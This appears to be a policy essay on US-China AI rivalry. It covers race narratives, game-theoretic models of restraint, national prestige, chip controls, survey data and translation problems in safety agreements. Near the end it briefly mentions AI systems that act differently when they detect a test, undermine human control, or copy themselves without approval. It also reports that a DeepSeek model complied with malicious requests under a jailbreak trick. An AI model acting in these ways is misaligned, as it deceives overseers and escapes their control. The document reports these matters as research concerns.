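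Chinese documents support the claim that China wants to lead in AI. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 aimed to make China a world leader by 2030. It set targets for the size of the industry and called for both military and civilian uses. American alarm about a race began with this plan.

The documents offer much less support for a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, with smart devices and AI agents in widespread use by 2027. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention "general artificial intelligence", but says only that China will explore paths to developing it. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI that is useful for many purposes, so it need not refer to a machine that matches people at everything.

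A government racing in secret to build AGI might leave it out of its published plans, but its spending would be harder to hide. Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require. If Katzke and Futerman are right that such a project would need very large data centres, other governments would probably notice one.

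Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News. The agency expected that spending to rise by another 75 percent in 2026, which would bring it to about $700 billion.

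But China may be spending little because it can't race, rather than because it doesn't want to. Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese laboratories blame export controls for their shortage of computing power. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer chips and less capital. Both accounts could be true, in which case we can infer little from China's present caution about what it would do with as many chips as the United States.

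Chinese companies' stated ambitions are harder to dismiss. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. A private race could draw the state in later, especially if one of these companies made a breakthrough with obvious military uses.

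American officials have good evidence that China is competing hard to develop and use AI, and that some Chinese companies want AGI, but little evidence of a national project to reach AGI first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who studies Chinese AI policy, sees the Chinese Communist Party's approach as practical, focused on what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. A government with those priorities might accept limits on superintelligence without giving up much, but would probably resist limits on ordinary AI products.

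### The case for a democratic lead

Even without a plan for AGI, China could be dangerous if it got there first. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would soon be able to do AI research, which would accelerate progress so much that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He argued that the leader could develop weapons that would overwhelm even a country with nuclear missiles, and he expected the Chinese government to join the race in earnest once it understood this.

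Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. They point out that it assumes the winner can keep control of a superintelligence. If the winner can't, it gains nothing by building one first. The doctrine also assumes that AI would make nuclear deterrence ineffective, which Fearon doubts.

Amodei's case for a lead rests more on safety. The interviewer Jordan Schneider asked him how someone who had warned about racing could support export controls, and Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He worries about a close race. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese developers were nearly level, they would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

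Armstrong and colleagues' racing model supports this argument. In the earlier example, where everyone knows the leader's capability, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the leader's level of safety and reduce the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. However, the leader in the model automatically uses its whole lead for precautions, whereas real companies might use it to build more powerful products.

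Anthropic also has evidence that it matters who leads. Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. The Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

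These military and political stakes are real even if there is no race to AGI. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good, and prefers to describe a continuing contest for advantage. That description fits the Chinese documents better, and it removes much of the reason to think a short delay would be fatal.

The plan's weak point is Fearon's commitment problem, since nothing would hold the United States to its promises once it had a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal when it is clear that America will win, including a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Anthropic likewise thinks safety talks will go best when America is well ahead. But Chinese leaders would have good reason to catch up or sabotage American projects before the lead became decisive. They would have less to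 fear from a smaller lead, but the United States would also have less reason to race for one.

### How the story can fulfil itself

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of merely talking about one. They warned that such talk could make careful debate about AI harder, and could start a real race if people acted on a false belief about a rival. Politicians had exaggerated a rival's strength before, as when they warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

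Suppose that, in an assurance game, each government holds back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will too. Both start at 75 percent, so both hold back. American companies then persuade US officials that China is racing. The officials' confidence in Chinese restraint falls to 60 percent, so the United States speeds up. Chinese officials see this, their confidence in American restraint falls to 40 percent, and China speeds up too. American officials now have proof that China is racing, although it wasn't when the companies first said so.

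Talk of a race can't cause one in a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would have raced anyway. The race narrative therefore does the most harm if its critics are right that China would accept restraint. In an assurance game, where each country would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too, talk of shared dangers could also fulfil itself by giving both governments that confidence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. But if China would race regardless, a reassuring story would only slow down the country that believed it.

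Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which argues that the idea of a race to a decisive advantage misrepresents what China is doing. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying it is plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely, but he criticizes American leaders for acting as if China had already entered a race for that advantage.

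There is little direct evidence that the idea of a race has changed Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is how the idea of a race would become self-fulfilling, but it is one person's account.

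The idea of a race with China may limit what officials feel able to offer, but it has not stopped them from negotiating. Before he led the American side of the 2026 talks, Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

### Who pays for each side of the argument

Many people who promote the race narrative profit from it. After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bought shares in energy companies, chip makers and data centres, and it grew to more than $1.5 billion. That gives him a financial reason to want an American build-out, though someone who sincerely expected one would probably have made the same investments.

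Critics of the race narrative have funders too. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also supported the research organisations behind Biden's chip controls. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and one of its founders now works for Anthropic. Transformer discloses most of these connections. Its article draws on a forthcoming paper that the article's writer and editor produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and another colleague, so the article isn't independent support for his view. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Andrea Miotti, one of Amadori's co-authors, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

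One foundation has funded both sides, so a list of donors doesn't show who is right. Some of the claims are easy to check without knowing who paid for them. For example, anyone who reads Chinese can see whether the AI+ Initiative mentions AGI. It is much harder to establish how much a few months' lead would help in a war, so readers have more reason to consider the commercial interests of whoever makes the estimate.

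## National status, self-reliance and technology policy

Commercial interests don't fully explain why governments want to lead in AI. Governments were competing for technological prestige long before AI companies began lobbying them, and they sometimes paid heavily for projects with little military or economic value. Officials who care about their country's rank may turn down an agreement that would make everyone safer.

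### Why both countries can't come first

Status is a country's standing in the eyes of others. Political scientists use the word both for membership in a group, such as the great powers, and for rank within it. The United States and China can both be great powers, but they can't both rank first. Safety is easier to share, because protecting Americans from an uncontrolled AI doesn't make Chinese people less safe.

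A limit on AI development could freeze the current ranking of countries. In the illustrative assurance game, each country gets 4 from joint restraint and 2 from joint racing. Suppose national pride adds 3 for the country that comes first and subtracts 3 for the country that comes second. If both stop while the United States is ahead, the United States gets 7 and China gets 1. If they race and are equally likely to win, pride adds nothing on average and each expects 2. China therefore prefers to race, even though restraint would be safer.

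How China decides depends on its chance of winning. If that chance is *q*, racing is worth

2 + 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 1,

which is more than 1 whenever *q* is above one-third. If the evidence supported a 25 percent chance, China should accept the limit, but overconfident officials who put it at 50 percent would refuse.

The United States could compensate China. If it handed over something worth 2, it would still have 5 and China would have 3, so both would be better off than in a race. Fearon thought side payments of this kind could usually solve the problem of indivisible goods. But publicly accepting compensation for second place might itself be humiliating, and the compensation would then be worth less to China than what the United States gave up.

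### Evidence from officials and from wars

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Jonathan Renshon tested whether people waste more money when they fear losing status. He recruited 77 people from a Harvard course for senior government officials and military officers, and 64 adults from the Boston area with similar backgrounds. Some wrote about a work situation in which they might lose status, some about one in which they might gain it, and the rest about a typical day.

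They then played a game for real money. Each player began with half an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. On every turn they could stop and keep their remaining money, or send up to 15 soldiers to try to capture the whole island and win $200. Renshon had rigged the game so that players steadily lost ground, and nobody won the prize.

People who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended on how much power they had in their working lives. After thinking about losing status, less powerful people wasted more money and more powerful people wasted less. Renshon concludes that power protects people from the harmful effects of threats to their status.

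This is suggestive evidence, but each of the three writing tasks had only about 47 participants, and they were worried about their standing among colleagues rather than their country's. If the result applies to governments, a country that feels weak would be more likely to keep spending on a race it was losing. Pomeroy's experiments suggest that feeling powerful also has a drawback, because it made people see more threats.

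In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Renshon inferred each country's status from its diplomatic ties. Countries with less status than their material strength would lead them to expect were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Starting a conflict and winning one also seemed to raise a country's status over the next five and ten years.

*Status from fighting* (Ward 2020) attributes Renshon's finding that fighting raises a country's status to a statistical error. Renshon had assumed a straight-line relationship between a country's material strength and changes in its diplomatic rank. When Ward dropped this assumption, starting a dispute no longer appeared to raise status, and winning one raised it less. Countries dissatisfied with their status may still fight more, since leaders may fight for status even if fighting doesn't bring it.

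Renshon's 2017 book *Fighting for Status* combines this research with historical cases. In *Roundtable-10-23*, a discussion of the book by Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), Robert Trager raises a problem with its finding that dissatisfied countries attack relatively weak ones. A dissatisfied country is by definition stronger than its status would suggest, so its targets will often look weak by comparison, whatever its leaders feel.

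### What Kennedy was paying for

The Apollo programme is a clearer case of a government paying for prestige. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. When American officials later polled Western Europeans, 78 percent of people in Britain thought the Soviets led in space and 7 percent thought the Americans did. President Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win, and NASA advised that landing people on the Moon offered the only sure chance.

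Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as building the first atomic bombs. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space." He said only the hope of beating the Soviets justified spending so much so quickly. This is better evidence of his motives than a speech, because he was arguing with a subordinate about money and had no audience to impress.

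Military and economic motives explain Apollo less well than prestige does. Apollo needed far more powerful rockets than any missile did, and robots could have done much of the science for less. The United States also lost interest after winning the race, and the last landing was in 1972. Prestige had a strategic purpose, though, because Kennedy feared that newly independent countries would side with the Soviet Union if they thought its system was better at science.

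China's Ming dynasty had paid for prestige on a similar scale. In 1405 the Yongle emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew, sent a fleet carrying about 26,000 soldiers into the Indian Ocean. This and six later expeditions persuaded as many as 48 states to acknowledge the emperor's superiority. The Ming court ended the voyages in the 1430s, under emperors who had inherited the throne legitimately and had less need to prove their right to rule. But few records of Yongle's decision to send the fleets survive, so his motives are less certain than Kennedy's.

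### Techno-nationalism and national visions

Techno-nationalism is the belief that a nation's security, wealth and standing depend on its own mastery of technology. Robert Reich, later the US labour secretary, popularised the term in a 1987 article in *The Atlantic*. He used it to criticise American efforts to keep foreigners, especially the Japanese, from exploiting American inventions. Earlier that year, opposition in Washington had led the Japanese company Fujitsu to abandon its purchase of the American chip maker Fairchild.

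In a 1994 book on Japan, the political scientist Richard Samuels described techno-nationalism as a strategy in which a country learns to make important technologies at home, spreads them through its economy and supports the companies that develop them. Techno-nationalists can therefore buy foreign technology, provided they learn from it.

Countries may also have different ideas about what a technology is for. Scholars call these shared visions sociotechnical imaginaries. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* (Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling) defines them as "imagined forms of social life and social order" centred on scientific and technological projects. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares the visions behind nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as a responsible regulator containing a technology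 that might run out of control. In South Korea, the dominant vision was "atoms for development", in which nuclear power would help build a modern nation.

Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led to very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. After Three Mile Island, American regulators didn't approve construction of another reactor until 2012, while South Korea kept building them. Material interests probably contributed too, since South Korea had very little oil or gas of its own.

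Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach applied the idea to AI in a 2022 article on the national strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments told a similar story, in which AI would inevitably transform society, foreign competitors were advancing and national leaders had to act. But they promised very different futures. Germany, for example, wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality, while France called its strategy "AI for Humanity".

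Bareis and Katzenbach point out that governments then spend money on these visions, which helps bring them about. An official who believes that AI's advance is inevitable may never ask whether countries could agree to slow it. Strategy documents are partly advertising, though, and a government that only wanted to help its own companies might use the same patriotic language.

### American dominance and Chinese self-reliance

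The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with a quotation from President Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The quotation is an epigraph rather than a negotiating position, though taken literally it rules out any agreement that would leave China level with the United States. Emmie Hine notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* that the plan itself has only three substantive references to China, and Trump later agreed to talks on AI.

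Chinese leaders more often speak of self-reliance. They connect it to the "century of humiliation", the period from the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took some of its territory. In 2016 Xi Jinping told a meeting of scientists that China had missed several technological revolutions and fallen from a world power to one that others bullied. In 2018 he said China could not get the most important technologies by asking, buying or begging. He called for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo meeting in April 2025.

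The 2018 speech came weeks after the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The ban forced ZTE to halt its main operations. Its dependence on American parts was a current problem, though Xi's language may also have drawn on old humiliations.

Other countries' treatment of China could still make it more determined to compete. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that states are especially likely to compete for status after a public humiliation. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books, describes Michelle Murray's similar argument that refusing to recognise a rising power's claim to status is the main cause of spirals of conflict. If they are right, announcing chip restrictions as a way to keep China in second place would provoke it more than justifying the same restrictions on narrow military grounds.

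A country can want to be self-reliant in AI without wanting to be first. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. A country can benefit from electricity without having invented it, so officials who take this comparison seriously may care less about winning a race to the most powerful model. They would still object to an agreement that left China dependent on American chips.

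### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI usually means AI that a country can develop or run under its own control, often with its own data and languages. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would gain many new customers if countries built their own AI, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence.

| Place | Programme | Continuing dependence |
|---|---|---|
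| European Union | A plan from 2025 for up to five "AI gigafactories", or very large computing centres, with €20 billion in funding | Mostly American chips |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with about $1.25 billion, which subsidises computing and Indian models | Mostly American chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned AI company founded in 2025 | American chips and export licences |
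| United Arab Emirates | A planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2025 | American chips, export licences and operators |

These programmes offer less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests, so some of their appeal may be symbolic. But they also have practical purposes. India needs models that work well in languages with relatively little text online. The American rule of January 2025 would have capped sales of advanced chips to India, the Gulf states and some members of the European Union. The Trump administration withdrew the rule, but its publication gave governments good reason to want an alternative supplier.

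Sovereign AI could make a global agreement harder to reach, since more governments would have projects to protect. If the United States and China agreed to stop everyone from building more powerful models, India might see this as a way to keep other countries behind. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets only five countries have nuclear weapons. However, sovereign AI programmes that need American chips give Washington leverage, because it can require safety measures as a condition of export.

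### Is it pride or interest?

Leaders often talk about honour and prestige when they may have something more practical in mind. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that abandoning Serbia would reduce Russia to "second place among the Powers". Renshon interprets this as concern for status. Jack Levy and William Mulligan think Russian leaders mainly feared that backing down would damage their reputation for resolve and shift the balance of power against them. When Sazonov reported to the tsar a day later, according to Levy and colleagues, he barely mentioned status and warned instead that Austria would dominate the Balkans.

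China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, although Chinese companies have been able to apply for them since the United States relaxed its rules in January 2026. In November, AsiaOne quoted Scott Bessent as saying there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, China seems to be giving up useful computing power for the sake of self-reliance.

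Either pride or a reasonable fear of being cut off could explain China's reluctance to buy H200 chips. Suppose the chips would bring China a benefit of 10 now, but buying them would slow its own chip industry and lead to a loss of 30 if the United States later stopped supplies. Buying would be worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off were below one-third. Chinese officials could easily think it was higher, because the United States has tightened and loosened its chip rules several times since 2022.

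China has also raised security concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in an earlier chip, the H20, that might let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The accusation may have been sincere or a convenient way to help Huawei, which needs customers in order to improve its own chips.

A simpler explanation is that the terms of sale made the H200 unattractive to Chinese companies. It is a second-tier chip, and the US government's 25 percent share of the proceeds may have raised its price. Until the Commerce Department moved to stop them in November, Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Bessent is an American official defending export controls, and he didn't say whether companies had chosen not to order the chips or Beijing had discouraged them.

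China imported more than $350 billion worth of chips in 2024, many of them for ordinary electronics, but it treats AI chips differently. National pride alone can't explain the difference. Security and industrial policy explain it better, because losing access to the best AI chips would do more damage and the government wants Huawei to make substitutes. Pride may still help the government persuade people to accept slower AI progress, and may make it embarrassing to change course later.

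An offer that removed the practical objections would be a better test. If the United States credibly guaranteed ten years of supply at a good price and let Chinese engineers inspect the chips, and Beijing still refused, pride would be a much more likely explanation. If Beijing approved purchases only when Huawei couldn't meet demand, industrial policy would be more likely.

The United States might hope to trade chips for Chinese limits on AI training, but in either case China may give up less for chips it is trying to do without.

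### Can safety bring prestige?

Countries can also compete to be admired for doing good. Levy and colleagues mention status hierarchies based on environmental and humanitarian issues rather than power. Norway, for example, has sought international standing through aid and peace diplomacy.

Britain tried something similar with AI. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted it to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". That November Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and founded an AI Safety Institute, and other governments soon set up their own. Sunak's wish for prestige probably helped, but this approach doesn't always work. When France hosted a later summit in 2025, it put more emphasis on investment, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration.

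Safety is harder to show off than a Moon landing. In the 1962 meeting, Kennedy complained that "nobody knows anything about" an expensive particle accelerator at Stanford that was supposed to make America the world leader in its field. Preventing an AI accident would attract even less attention. Governments that want credit for safety therefore need visible achievements, such as being the first to let foreign inspectors into a large data centre.

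Countries may also compete for the status of leading an agreement. Days after the American Action Plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for governance through the United Nations and help for developing countries. Hine sees the Chinese plan as part of an effort to portray China as a leader in using AI for the good of humanity. China also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. The Trump administration rejects centralised global governance of AI, and an American official might oppose even a sensible safety rule because accepting it would make China look like the leader.

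Careful staging can reduce this problem. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin couldn't agree on who should enter the room first, so they entered at the same time through separate doors. American and Chinese negotiators could similarly write a safety standard together, announce it simultaneously in both capitals and take turns hosting the meetings.

The United States could also offer China recognition as an equal member of a small group, without giving up its own status. Trump did something like this in October 2025, when he called a meeting with Xi "the G2". But membership is prestigious partly because it excludes others. India, Europe and the Gulf states might refuse to follow rules that two self-appointed leaders wrote without them.

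## Cultural differences in how AI and its risks are understood

Negotiators might disagree about what makes an AI dangerous even if they had settled the question of rank. People who attribute this disagreement to culture often fail to distinguish three claims: that people in China and the United States feel differently about AI, that officials in the two countries reason differently, and that important words have no exact equivalent in the other language. There is good evidence for the different feelings and the translation problem, but much weaker evidence that officials reason differently.

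### Enthusiasm in China, nervousness in America

The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026 for its annual AI Monitor. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement or, for the last statement, thought it likely.

| Statement | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 85 | 38 | 50 |
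| They make me excited | 83 | 33 | 47 |
| They make me nervous | 40 | 64 | 31 |
| They should have to disclose that they use AI | 86 | 82 | 68 |
| AI will make my country's economy better in the next 3 to 5 years | 77 | 24 | 24 |
| AI will replace my current job in the next 5 years | 52 | 25 | 36 |

The Japanese answers make it hard to attribute Chinese enthusiasm to a general East Asian outlook. Japanese respondents were even less nervous than Chinese ones, but far less excited, and only as hopeful as Americans about the economy. India and Indonesia came closest to China on the question about benefits, with 80 and 77 percent. Ipsos found that people tend to be excited about AI in countries where they expect it to improve the economy, and this expectation may explain more of the enthusiasm than Confucian tradition does.

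Chinese respondents were also twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to take their jobs, so their enthusiasm doesn't come from expecting no disruption. Ipsos asked about "products and services", which probably made people think of chatbots and translation apps, and people who love those might still want a treaty on superintelligence.

AI experts in the United States and the American public differ in their views of AI about as much as Americans and Chinese people do. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Among the experts, 73 percent thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with only 23 percent of the public. That 50-point gap is slightly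 larger than the 47-point gap between China and the United States on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

### Can we compare the answers?

Small differences in wording and method can change survey results substantially, even within one country. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest figure of any country in Stanford HAI's chart. When Pew asked that same spring about regulating AI "effectively", 44 percent of Americans said they trusted the government to do so.

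Comparing China with a democracy is harder, because Chinese respondents may worry about who will see their answers. Researchers can measure this caution with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter and a colleague used this method in China. About 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments estimated support at between 50 and 70 percent.

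AI products are a much safer subject than the Party, so people probably have less to hide. Subtracting 40 points from the Chinese figure for benefits, the largest correction those experiments would suggest, would still leave it at 45 percent, above the American 38 percent. Chinese respondents also don't seem to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, since most did not say that AI made them nervous.

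The missing data on China is a bigger problem. Stanford HAI's chart of trust in one's own government to regulate AI doesn't include China, and China is the only one of the 32 countries in Ipsos's survey without a figure for the question about using AI to make political advertisements. The surveys therefore provide the least information about Chinese opinion on the most political questions.

Online surveys in developing countries can include too many young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI gives this warning about a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, but adds that the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

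A third problem is that people can only judge what they have heard about. Chinese censors limit criticism of government technology, so a Chinese respondent may sincerely approve of AI and still change their mind after reading what an American has read. An American might become more hopeful after living in a city where AI had made hospital visits quicker.

Public opinion probably constrains the American government more than the Chinese government, because American leaders have to win elections. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states, 41 percent of Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 percent feared that it would go too far. This might widen the range of safety rules that could win domestic approval in the United States, but we can infer little from it about support for rules shared with China.

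### Do Chinese and American officials think differently?

Abbe reviews decades of experiments comparing how people in East Asia and the West think. In one, participants chose which two of a panda, a monkey and a banana belonged together. Americans tended to choose the panda and the monkey, which are both animals, while Chinese participants tended to choose the monkey and the banana, because monkeys eat bananas. Psychologists call the Chinese pattern holistic thinking, meaning attention to context and relationships, and the American one analytic thinking.

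Chinese participants were also more likely to expect a trend to reverse, and American participants were more likely to expect it to continue. If officials shared these tendencies, American officials might expect a lead in AI to last, and Chinese officials might expect to overtake the United States. Each government would then have less reason to accept a limit on AI.

Researchers have also compared how well people from different cultures take someone else's point of view. Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar had American and Chinese students move objects around a grid on the instructions of a "director" who could not see into some of its boxes. Sixty-five percent of the American students at some point moved the wrong object or had to ask which one the director meant, while only one Chinese student did, and only once. But when other researchers gave a similar task to British and Taiwanese adults, both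 groups showed similar biases.

Mixed results of this kind are common. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* (Cao et al., 2024) repeated experiments that had previously shown cultural differences, from judging the size of circles to explaining a criminal's motives. Five tasks showed robust differences, five showed none and two showed small differences in the opposite direction. Abbe's description of these results as "very few differences" slightly overstates the failure to replicate.

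Questionnaires give more consistent results. PsyPost's *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* describes a meta-analysis covering 28 countries, which ranked South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong highest in dialectical thinking, the readiness to accept contradiction and expect change. But the questionnaire measured how people see themselves, and someone who admits to being contradictory may still see a rival as simply hostile.

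Even a real difference between averages says little about any one official. Suppose Chinese officials score 0.3 standard deviations higher than American officials on attention to context, and scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The probability that a randomly chosen Chinese official outscores a randomly chosen American is

Φ(0.3 / √2) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no difference at all it would be 0.50. An American negotiator who assumed that the person across the table was the holistic thinker would be wrong 42 percent of the time.

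People also change how they think according to the situation. The Chinese students who sorted pandas and monkeys differed less from Americans when they did the task in English. *Is China Now Bicultural?*, a summary of an article in the *British Journal of Psychology*, describes how researchers showed young people in mainland China pictures associated with China, the United States or neither, then tested their thinking style. The results suggested that the participants can switch between cultural habits of thought. Many of the Chinese officials who deal with Americans speak English and have studied abroad, so they may be especially good at switching.

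Abbe concludes that Chinese observers may have a "slight advantage" in understanding varied reasons for other people's behaviour. But almost all the experiments used students or members of the public, and few of the tasks involved rivals. When Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked about military disputes, Chinese respondents were less charitable than Americans.

Some of the errors most likely to obstruct an agreement appear in both countries. Abbe reports that loss aversion, overconfidence and suspicion of outsiders are common across cultures, though loss aversion varies in strength.

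People can also exaggerate cultural differences. Shira Mor and colleagues asked American and British students to estimate the values of Chinese students. The American and British students overestimated how much the Chinese students put the group before the individual, when the two groups' values were in fact quite similar. An official who has read a little cultural psychology might also overestimate such differences, and be more confident in the estimate.

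This research may still have practical lessons. In an experiment on settling disputes, Americans who wanted quick, firm answers preferred a neutral third party, while Chinese participants who wanted them preferred someone they knew. If the American and Chinese governments had to choose an investigator for a suspected breach, they might each propose a different kind of person and take the other's choice as a sign of bad faith. A joint panel with some members known to each side and a chair from a third country might satisfy both.

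### When the same clause means two things

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "AI safety" for preventing a system from causing accidental harm or getting out of control, and "AI security" for protecting the system from theft and attack or a country from its misuse. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that it would focus on crime and national security. A Chinese translator could use *anquan* in both names, which would hide the change. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 likewise covers faulty models, cyberattacks and the manipulation of public opinion under one heading.

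Suppose an agreement requires each country to report serious "AI safety incidents", and the Chinese text uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Hackers then steal a powerful model from an American company. The US government doesn't report the theft, because the model did not malfunction. The Chinese government learns of the theft and concludes that the US has violated the agreement.

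A security exception could do even more damage. Most governments would want a clause letting them withhold information that affects their security. If the translator used *anquan* throughout, the Chinese text would require both countries to share information about *anquan*, except where it concerned *anquan*. Adding the word for "national" would only partly help, because China's official concept of national security includes the economy, culture and technology as well as defence.

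The usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is similarly ambiguous, because its broader meaning covers any chatbot that can do many tasks. If the United States and China promised to test every system covered by the term before release, Americans using the broader meaning might accuse China of releasing dozens of untested chatbots. Chinese officials using the narrower meaning could reply that nobody in China had built such a system.

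The 2026 talks have created this problem in English too. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after both leaders agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". But China's list of results called it an AI dialogue, and Chinese newspapers have used the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

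A literal Chinese translation of "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), would suggest AI far beyond human ability, not AI in general. If the incident channel covered only "SI incidents", a Chinese official could decide that an AI agent loose in an American power company did not qualify, because it was no smarter than a person. Governments might also disagree about what a promise not to build SI covered, with one thinking it had given up only a hypothetical machine and the other thinking it had banned its entire AI industry.

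Diplomats sometimes deliberately leave differences between translations in place. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, Washington "acknowledged" in the English text the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used *chengren* (承认), which is closer to "recognises". American officials said they would go by the English version, and both governments could defend the agreement at home. This ambiguity was tolerable because neither country had to act on a deadline, but an official with an hour to decide whether to report a runaway AI agent needs clear wording.

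Definitions based on what a system does, or on how much computing power its developers used, would avoid much of the trouble. Negotiators could also test a draft by giving officials from each country their own version and asking which of 20 invented incidents they would have to report. Their disagreements would show where the wording needed work.

### Misunderstanding or different values?

In a 2020 article on cross-cultural cooperation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that people underestimate how much mistrust and misunderstanding obstruct cooperation on AI, relative to deep differences in values. They added that countries can cooperate without agreeing on everything, and can often accept the same practical rule for different reasons. They recommended more translation of important documents and more exchanges between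 researchers.

Stereotypes about values can mislead. Westerners often say that Chinese people don't care about privacy, but when Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2018 that they were willing to trade it for convenience, many Chinese internet users were furious.

Joint scientific statements also support the article's argument. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Singapore Consensus of 2026, a list of research priorities for AI safety, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The problems the contributors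 thought most urgent included AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test and systems that undermine human control.

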